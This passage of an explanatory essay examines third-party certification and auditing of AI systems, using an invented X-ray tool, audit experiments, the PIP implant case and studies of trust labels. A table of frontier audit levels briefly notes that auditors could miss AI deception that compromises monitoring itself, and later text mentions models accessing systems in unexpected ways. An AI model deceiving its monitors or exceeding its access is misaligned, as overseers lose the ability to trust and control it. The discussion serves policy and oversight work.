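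Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them. A few dishonest or unskilled firms therefore cannot fully explain the false reports. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when they began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise when the payments began.

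A scheme for AI could copy most of this. The scheme's owner could charge every maker of X-ray software the same fee, assign a qualified assessor at random, and pay a second laboratory to repeat a fifth of the tests. The companies would still pay, but they could no longer choose their assessors. If an assessor falsified one report, there would be a 20% chance that the second laboratory repeated the test. If the assessor falsified ten, the chance that it repeated at least one of those tests would be 89%.

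Repeat tests work for the miss rate because someone else can measure it again, as they can with pollution. They would work less well for a safety case or a management system audit, where two honest assessors may disagree.

### Breast implants and the duty to be alert

A certifier can also fail by looking at too little. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. PIP had chosen its own notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced, and never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010.

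Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV and argued that looking at invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. TÜV said its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015).

The European court held that the law then in force did not generally oblige a notified body to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But a notified body had a "duty to be alert". If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

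This duty has a gap, because a certifier that announces its visits and never checks the accounts is unlikely to find such evidence. In 2021, a French appeals court ruled that TÜV should have noticed that the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier did not match the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). By then, the EU had adopted a new medical device regulation that made unannounced audits compulsory.

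The same kind of check would be useful for AI. Suppose the invented company says it trained its tool on 200,000 scans, but its contracts with hospitals cover only 150,000. An auditor who compares the two figures will ask where the other 50,000 came from, a question that may not come up if the auditor reads only the company's procedure for obtaining scans.

### Whether accreditation and liability are enough

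Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that a certifier has more to lose than one client. If it does poor work, it can lose its accreditation, and the people harmed can sue it.

Both cases had similar restraints. Gujarat could withdraw an auditor's certification, and EU law required notified bodies to be independent, competent and insured. But the Gujarat result is weaker evidence against accreditation than it may seem, because the regulator trusted the audits so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. A more active accreditation body might have caught the false readings, but only if it had repeated some of the measurements, because a check of the auditors' qualifications and procedures would have found little wrong.

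Courts decided liability slowly and unpredictably in the PIP case. A French court found TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018 and called vigilance an obligation (Medical Xpress, 2018). Courts were still setting compensation in 2023, when 13 victims won an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). PIP had gone into liquidation in 2010. TÜV denied responsibility, and one of its lawyers suggested that the victims had made it a scapegoat because it was solvent (Euronews, 2021).

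The outcome also depended on the country. According to The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, French victims had some early success, but every German court that ruled on TÜV's liability before the case reached Germany's highest civil court rejected the claims. A certifier that cannot predict whether it will have to pay damages has less reason to spend money on extra checks.

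Liability would be even weaker for many AI systems. The hypothetical tool misses ten collapsed lungs in group B, but would miss only five if it worked as well there as in group A. A careless certifier is therefore partly to blame for about five of the missed patients, but nobody can tell which five, so any of the ten would struggle to prove that the certifier's mistake had harmed them. The women with PIP implants could at least show that they had received a defective product.

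### Who is competent to assess AI

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and covers matters such as what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. In Britain, UKAS has been developing accreditation for these certifiers.

The standard should help keep out firms that can audit a factory but know nothing about machine learning. It does not cover the competence to test a product. An auditor could meet its requirements and know that the same patients must not appear in both the training and test data, yet be unable to design a test of the invented tool's miss rate. Besides certifying management systems, many companies that sell "AI assurance" offer services such as bias audits and performance tests.

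The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tried to address this wider market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The roadmap counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but independent third parties were a relatively small part of it. The obstacles it names are uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information, and too few forums for joint research on new methods. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that companies without clear guidance may err on the side of withholding information.

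The government considered three ways to improve quality, which ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) describes:

| Remedy | What it would verify | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The skills of individual assessors | Gives people a career path and lets firms show their staff's credentials | Needs courses and qualifications that hardly exist yet |
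| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit | Makes that method more consistent quickly | Expensive, especially for small firms, and may soon be out of date |
| Accreditation | The assessment firm as a whole | Gives firms a recognised mark of quality | Relies on technical standards, of which there are still few |

The government decided to start with the people who assess AI. According to Tech Monitor, it rejected process certification for now as too complex, lengthy and expensive, and considered accreditation not yet viable. It thought a regulated professional register might also be premature, so it planned a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later lead to professional certification. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

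Starting with individual auditors is sensible when there are few standards to accredit firms against, because a good statistician will still be useful after the standards change. But the Gujarat experiment suggests that this approach has limits. The auditors there already had degrees and certificates, yet the same audit firms became more honest when someone other than the companies they audited chose and paid them. A voluntary code of ethics doesn't change who chooses and pays the auditor.

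Progress has been modest. An AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has a year to write the code of ethics, build the skills framework, and map the information that assessors need from their clients. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so its later stages depend on whether the succeeding government keeps the plan.

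### Outside evaluators of the most advanced models

Access is hardest to arrange for the most advanced general-purpose models. A hospital can try the invented X-ray tool on its own scans. An outsider who wants to know whether a language model could help someone build a weapon may need to test versions without safeguards, read internal documents and examine the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a leak could be dangerous.

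Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose AI models and the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A 2026 Commission draft spelled this out as access to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's employees can see. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the change because some serious risks do not show up when evaluators can only send questions to a model and read its answers.

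Developers also hire outside evaluators, and the AI Office wants a way to judge them. In July 2026 it discussed a proposed scoring system with experts from 19 organisations. It published its conclusions in October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It concluded that evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and in testing models, and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants in the July discussion asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

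If the AI Office added up evaluators' scores for independence and expertise, an expert evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer could outrank a slightly less expert one that does not. Setting a separate minimum for each score would prevent this.

### Four levels of frontier audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI companies. At higher levels, auditors have more access and more time, and rely less on what the company says about itself.

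| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of a model and see a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months. They also interview staff, read safety cases and sample training logs | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
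| 3, high | Several years. They have full access to models and can examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous. They also verify the hardware and make unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors might report that after three weeks they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they would also repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks would have exposed the invented company that showed the statistician only its best result, if the auditors had sampled the right records.

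Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. But the proposal is useful even to a sceptic, because when a report states its level, readers can tell what the auditors were in no position to find.

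The levels also cover independence. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want progress on research into such payment models by the end of 2026, before the industry gets used to choosing its own auditors. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, require a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer, and keep auditing separate from consulting.

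Some ordinary safeguards are hard to apply to so few companies. In other fields, auditors' independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier companies paying equal amounts would get about 17% of its fees from each, so it would need other clients to stay under either limit. Many of the people with the right expertise also own shares in the companies they would have to examine.

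### Six companies hire auditors before they have standards

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The White House announced the deadline after a meeting on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same deadline, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce how it will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to put minimum standards for those controls in place and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

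The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. Until the requirements exist, an auditor can investigate and report its findings, but it cannot say whether a company conforms to them.

Hiring the auditor before writing the standards can also weaken the audit. Nobody can check whether an auditor has the right expertise without knowing what it will assess, since an expert in computer security may know little about how to test a model's aims. A company that has already hired its auditor can write standards that this auditor will find it easy to confirm the company meets. If the auditor helps write the standards, it will later have to judge its own work.

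Hiring auditors early lets them point out any draft standard that is impossible to check, and gives the two sides time to agree on access. A month's gap is also short, and would do little harm if the auditors started their formal assessment only after the standards were final.

The content of the standards matters more than the gap. The White House wants the controls to ensure that models do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor cannot test this until someone specifies which access is expected, how a company must detect unexpected access and how quickly it must respond. The announcement also calls the standards "internal". If each of the six companies writes its own, a company with lax standards could pass its audit while one with stricter standards fails.

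## Whether certification earns the trust of developers, deployers, users and regulators

Trust in an AI system can be unwarranted even if the system has the property people trust it for. To be warranted, the trust has to depend on evidence that would probably have looked different if the system were worse. A radiologist who trusts the invented X-ray tool because its maker has a professional-looking website happens to be right that it finds most collapsed lungs, but she would trust a useless tool with the same website just as much.

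A certificate could be that evidence. The argument for relying on one has four premises:

1. **Need.** People cannot check the property themselves.
2. **Tracking.** Systems that have the property are much more likely to get the certificate than systems that lack it.
3. **Understanding.** People know which property the certificate covers.
4. **Reliance.** They rely on the system as far as the certificate supports, and no further.

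People would not need the certificate if they could easily check the system themselves. If any of the other premises is false, a certificate may still raise trust, but that trust will be unwarranted.

### Markets in which buyers cannot tell good from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain why it matters that buyers cannot check quality. Suppose a good X-ray tool is worth €100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its maker €70,000 to supply, while a poor tool is worth €20,000 and costs €10,000. Half the tools are good, but hospitals cannot tell which, so they will pay at most the average value, €60,000. At that price the makers of good tools lose money and leave the market. Hospitals then realise that only poor tools remain and pay no more than €20,000. A good tool sold for €85,000 would benefit both the hospital and the maker, but the hospital has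 no reason to believe that the tool is good.

Buyers might learn from experience instead. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people, who judged ten skin images, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews. For each, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the systems were "lemons", which were right 15% of the time, while the rest were right 90% of the time. Participants earned money for correct answers and found out after every round whether they had been right.

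Participants who saw only the systems' names learned little in 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few, and so used AI too little, and underestimated it when there were many, and so used AI too much. The researchers replaced the systems after every round, which made learning harder than it is for a hospital that keeps one tool for years. But a hospital gets worse feedback, because a collapsed lung that the tool misses may go unnoticed for days.

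Outside evidence is therefore needed, but some people need it more than others. A large hospital can test the hypothetical tool on its own scans in a few months, while a patient has no way to test it.

### Why poor sellers may want the certificate most

In economics, a signal is an action by a better-informed party that reveals a quality the other side cannot see. Michael Spence, who developed the theory in the 1970s, showed that a signal works only if it is harder or more expensive to send for those who lack that quality.

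In the invented market, suppose that certification costs a maker €15,000 a year, that each maker serves one hospital, and that hospitals pay the full €100,000 for a certified tool. The maker of a good tool then earns €15,000 a year. The maker of a poor tool can charge €80,000 more with a certificate, so applying is worth the fee if its chance of passing is above 15/80, or about 19%. If it serves ten hospitals, a chance of 2% is enough. The fee therefore deters few makers of poor tools, so the test itself has to screen them out.

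A lax certification test can attract the least trustworthy applicants, a problem economists call adverse selection. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) checked websites that held privacy seals against independent data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants' practices, and a doubtful site had more to gain from a seal than a site that people already trusted.

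An invented market of 1,000 tools illustrates how this can happen even when a certifier rejects half of the poor ones:

| Invented market | Good tools | Poor tools | Share that are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Tools whose makers apply | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| Certified | 80 | 60 | 43% |
| Not certified | 720 | 140 | 16% |

A hospital would do better to choose an uncertified tool. Erlei and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what a label is worth, and the same formula applies here. If *λ* is the share of poor tools among the applicants, *γ* the chance that a good tool passes and *β* the chance that a poor one does, then

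share of certified tools that are good = (1 − *λ*)*γ* / ((1 − *λ*)*γ* + *λβ*)

With *λ* = 0.6, *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, this gives 57%. To bring the share of poor tools among certified ones below 5%, the certifier would have to reject more than 96% of poor applicants. Making certification compulsory could also help. If all 1,000 makers had to apply, the same lax test would certify 800 good tools and 100 poor ones, so only 11% of certified tools would be poor.

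Whether a certificate reflects a tool's quality depends on who applies as well as on how good the test is. Certifiers that applicants choose and pay also have a reason to certify poor tools.

### What people take a label to mean

Most research on whether people understand AI certificates concerns labels, the simple marks that certifiers use to communicate with the public. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) used an existing label in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative foundation. For this label, auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction.

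In interviews about these headings, eleven of twelve laypeople understood "security" roughly as the label's designers meant it, nine understood "data protection" and eight "reliability". Only two had expected what "fair user interaction" covers, which includes equal treatment of users and a ban on using their data to charge them different prices. The sample is too small to estimate how common each misunderstanding is, but the gap between eleven and two is large.

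Interviewees also wanted a criterion for accuracy. One wanted assurance that the AI had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%, and some worried that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". In a later survey, only 55% of respondents agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. The criteria under "reliability" include keeping the service running, but a hospital that saw the word on such a label might assume it meant that the X-ray tool rarely misses a collapsed lung.

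*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of the seals studied, participants understood those for verification of the AI system least, even though they wanted verification most.

The word "trustworthy" may also mislead people into thinking that a product is benevolent. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge driving aids described with the same word. "Trustworthy" raised ratings of how easy the technology is to use and how benevolent it is. It made no clear difference to the other 11 measures, including trust in the technology's ability. With 13 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce two or more such differences about 14% of the time, so the result is tentative. If the effect is real, it is a reason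 to keep the word off certificates, because driving aids have no intentions towards their users.

### Experiments on whether labels raise trust

Scharowski and colleagues also surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, chosen to match the population by age and gender. Each respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated the same two uses again after being told that the AI had received it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. The study had no control group, so part of the increase may come from answering the same question a second time after reading about the label.

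Random assignment avoids that problem. de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with fictional AI systems and measured trust on a seven-point scale:

- **128 people** read about MyJob, a system that decides which applicants get an interview. Those who saw a label rated its competence about one point higher.
- **232 people** saw MyJob with no label, a simple label, or one that also listed the EU expert group's seven requirements. The simple label added about two points and the detailed one about 2.6.
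- **846 people**, mostly in the UK, rated two systems each. The label raised the average rating of competence from 4.3 to 5.1, and the effect was similar for hiring and for music.

People also said they were more willing to use the labelled systems. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is uncertain because the same simple label had twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first.

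By contrast, a preregistered study by Wischnewski and colleagues, who fixed their plan before collecting data, found that seals did not generally affect trust. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may help explain the larger effects in the three experiments by de Almeida and colleagues. They told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a check by a panel of experts, whereas real labels come from organisations that many people have never heard of.

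All these results concern what people say. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (*Formal verification for roboadvisors*, 2025) also asked what people would do. They told 520 participants to imagine inheriting money and being able to let an adviser invest some of it. One group was given a robo-adviser, a program that invests on a client's behalf, with no further information. A second group was told that a reliable agency had certified the robo-adviser as unbiased, and a third that a mathematical proof showed it takes the client's preferences into account. The rest were given a certified human adviser.

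The type of assurance made almost no difference to stated trust. The median investment was €65,000 with the formally verified program and €50,000 in the comparison, but Tausch and colleagues report this difference only as a description of their sample. The difference also concerns a proof rather than a certificate, and the money was imaginary. The study supports measuring stated trust and behaviour separately more strongly than it supports the claim that proofs or certificates change behaviour.

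Participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed, and the result changed their trust much more than the assurance had. But a single outcome is weak evidence of how reliable a system is. Suppose a hospital thinks it equally likely that its X-ray tool misses 6% or 12% of collapsed lungs. If the tool misses the next one, the probability that its miss rate is 12% rises only from one half to two thirds. A test on 500 cases should affect radiologists' trust far more, but they may give more weight to the one miss they remember.

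### More trust and more accurate trust

A label can raise trust without making that trust more accurate. MyJob does not exist, so the label could not have made anyone's beliefs about it more correct. The detailed label raised trust more than the simple one even though participants were given no test results, and a dishonest company could have used either label.

Labels can also lower trust in unlabelled systems without good reason. In the largest of the three experiments, people who saw an unlabelled system paired with a labelled one rated the unlabelled system's competence at 3.9, while people who saw no labels rated it at 4.2. The lower rating would be sensible if good systems nearly always had a label. In the hypothetical market where mostly makers of poor tools apply for labels, it would push hospitals away from the better tools.

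*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) focuses on how accurately people assess a system's trustworthiness, which comes before how much they trust it. To measure this accuracy, researchers need to test both good and bad systems and see whether people rely more on the good ones.

The experiment by Erlei and colleagues meets this condition. Some participants saw a label with each system's accuracy. All the good systems had a high figure, but so did a third of the lemons, which had done well in tests despite poor training data. A high figure was therefore worth less when there were more lemons. Participants could earn up to 300 coins in each set of ten rounds:

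| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high figure is good | Effect of the labels on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36 coins more |
| 6 | 67% | 24 coins more |
| 9 | 25% | No clear change |

The gains were about one more correct answer in ten. With labels, participants chose better systems but did not use AI more often. Another group, for whom nine of the ten systems were poor, also saw the quality of the training data, so they could identify the good system with certainty. They let it make only 58% of decisions and earned about 20% less than if they had always used it.

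People in this experiment used information fairly well when choosing between systems, but badly when deciding how much to rely on the one they chose. The labels were also accurate by design, and a real certificate may not be. So there is reasonable evidence that a good certificate can help a hospital choose a tool, but much less evidence that it will lead radiologists to use the tool with the right amount of caution.

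### The case for certifying benefit

Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, think independent certification can repair the market that Akerlof described. Companies that invest heavily in safety and fairness cannot prove it to outsiders, so buyers discount their claims along with everyone else's. Investors also have difficulty judging these claims. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

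One proposal would require certification in high-stakes fields to include evidence of benefit as well as of limited harm. A comparison of ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, found none that requires a provider to show that its system does any good. The proposal responds to a fear that companies will treat the legal minimum as the goal. Its certificate would have tiers. The lowest would use evidence that many responsible companies already have, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. One model is LEED, a four-level rating system for green buildings.

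The invented X-ray tool shows why benefit needs a separate measurement. Suppose radiologists see flagged scans 40 minutes sooner on average. They work no faster than before, so the time saved on the 1,040 flagged scans adds almost five minutes to the wait for each of the other 8,960. The tool helps 470 patients with a collapsed lung, but the 30 whose collapse it misses wait slightly longer. Checking the tool against limits on misses and false alarms would not show whether it saved 40 minutes or only four because the queue was already short. A hospital with hardly any queue could waste its money on a tool that passed every safety test.

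Evidence of benefit takes time and money to gather, however, because it requires comparing results with and without the system. The Swedish mammography trial took nearly five years to report in full. People also have to agree on what counts as a benefit, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the affected communities to help define it. The tiers may also mislead buyers, who may see the word "certified" and overlook that a product reached only the lowest level.

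The Council's paper answers three objections:

- **Certification may need measurements that companies do not have.** The reply is that leading AI developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. This is convincing for the lowest tier. It is less so for the higher ones, because by the paper's own account there are no mature measures of benefit.
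- **Binding law may be more legitimate than voluntary certification.** Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that law has more authority, but they expect certification to give buyers a usable signal while legislation catches up. That depends on certifiers having standards to apply, and in Europe most of those are late too.
- **Buyers may not care.** Many choose by price, convenience, speed or brand. The proposed answer is to build certificates into purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation. This is probably right, but it concedes that a certificate may change little by itself.

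### Developers

A developer wants to know what its product has to achieve and whether customers will reward it for achieving that. A certification scheme with fixed limits gives engineers a target, such as missing no more than 10% of cases in each group. Where a law or a large buyer requires the certificate, it also lets the developer sell to customers it otherwise couldn't.

Assessment costs more per customer for companies with fewer customers. A €15,000 assessment adds €1,500 per customer for a company that supplies ten hospitals, and €15,000 for a newcomer that supplies one.

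Disclosure also carries a less obvious risk for companies. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, a company that documents its system's limitations gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it a guide to its weaknesses, a risk it could avoid by saying little. Erlei and colleagues note that the theory that honest companies should want to disclose often fails in practice, because sellers publish favourable results and bury the rest. In that theory, if revealing quality is free and buyers can verify it, the best company will disclose to stand out, the next best will follow so that nobody takes it for worse than it is, and eventually only the worst will stay silent. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, add that developers in a race may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier.

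A certifier can reduce the problem by examining everything in confidence and publishing only the result. But if it publishes only "pass", the hospital cannot learn that the invented tool misses twice as many collapsed lungs in group B. A better solution is to require every applicant to disclose the same few figures, so that no company suffers for being the only one to disclose them.

The developer of the X-ray tool would therefore benefit most from a product certificate with numerical limits that the scheme owner set before the test. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might impress some customers, but the engineers could not use it to judge whether their next version is good enough.

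### Deployers

A deployer, such as a hospital, has to choose a product and then use it within its limits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect certificates to matter most at purchase. They cite the precedent of SOC 2, an American auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data. No law required it, but large companies began to demand SOC 2 reports from their suppliers, who soon had little choice but to provide them. This shows that buyers can make an assessment necessary, but not whether the assessment made the data safer.

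A hospital can demand a certificate with little effort, which is useful but also risky. A purchasing officer who only has to tick a box has no reason to read the conditions of use. Suppose the certificate gives only the overall miss rate of 6%, from a test in which one in five patients with a collapsed lung belonged to group B. If the miss rate is 10% for group B and 5% for everyone else, a hospital where four in five such patients belong to group B should expect a rate of 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10%, or 9%. The hospital can calculate this only if the certificate gives the rate for each group.

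The hospital needs to know whether the tool will work there. For that, it needs a product certificate for the exact version, stating the permitted thresholds and scanner models and the results for each patient group, and then a short trial on its own scans. A certificate for the company's management system would be a useful addition.

### Users

Radiologists who use the invented X-ray tool need to know how carefully they still have to read the scans it doesn't flag. In the test, 30 of the 8,960 unflagged scans, or about one in 300, showed a collapsed lung. A radiologist who sees that figure on a certificate could easily conclude that skimming unflagged scans is safe, which is how the number of overlooked collapsed lungs doubled in the invented hospital.

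The radiologists need a certificate that covers both the program and their own work with it, and it should state plainly that a missing flag is no reason to read less carefully. A short notice beside the queue would probably help more than a certification seal.

Patients are not users in the same sense, because they do not choose the tool and may not know it exists. A patient with chest pain wants to know whether the software could leave someone like her waiting too long. Only an assessment of the whole service that sets a limit on missed cases in each group would answer that, and in practice she has to trust the hospital to have asked for one. Public labels make more sense for products that people choose themselves, such as a chatbot for health advice, and the study by Wischnewski and colleagues suggests that these labels will work only if people trust the issuer.

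### Regulators

A regulator has to find the tools that break the law but has far too few staff to test them all. Suppose there are 1,000 tools on the market, 100 of them break the legal limit, and the regulator can inspect 50 a year. If it picks them at random, it will find about five that break the limit. Now suppose certifiers have passed 900 of the tools and rejected 100, and that 18 of the passed tools and 82 of the rejected ones break the limit. If the regulator picks its 50 at random from the rejected tools, it will find about 41 that break the limit.

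This saving makes the regulator depend on private judgement. If it never inspects certified tools, it will not notice when certifiers become lax. It could use 10 of its 50 inspections on randomly chosen certified tools, but it would then find about 33 offenders instead of 41. If the share of offenders among certified tools then rose from 2% to 10%, those 10 inspections would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. EU law creates a similar dependence when it requires authorities to presume that a provider conforms because it followed a standard.

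A regulator can limit the dependence by deciding what certifiers must check. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess AI systems against safety and governance objectives that the state defines. The state decides what is acceptable only if it defines those objectives precisely. If it asks only for "appropriate" accuracy, the private assessors will decide how accurate a system must be.

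For the X-ray tool, the regulator needs a certificate from an accredited third party, based on limits that a public authority has set or approved. It also needs the right to see the test data and repeat the test. A voluntary seal based on the issuer's own criteria would be of little use to the regulator, however much the public trusted it.
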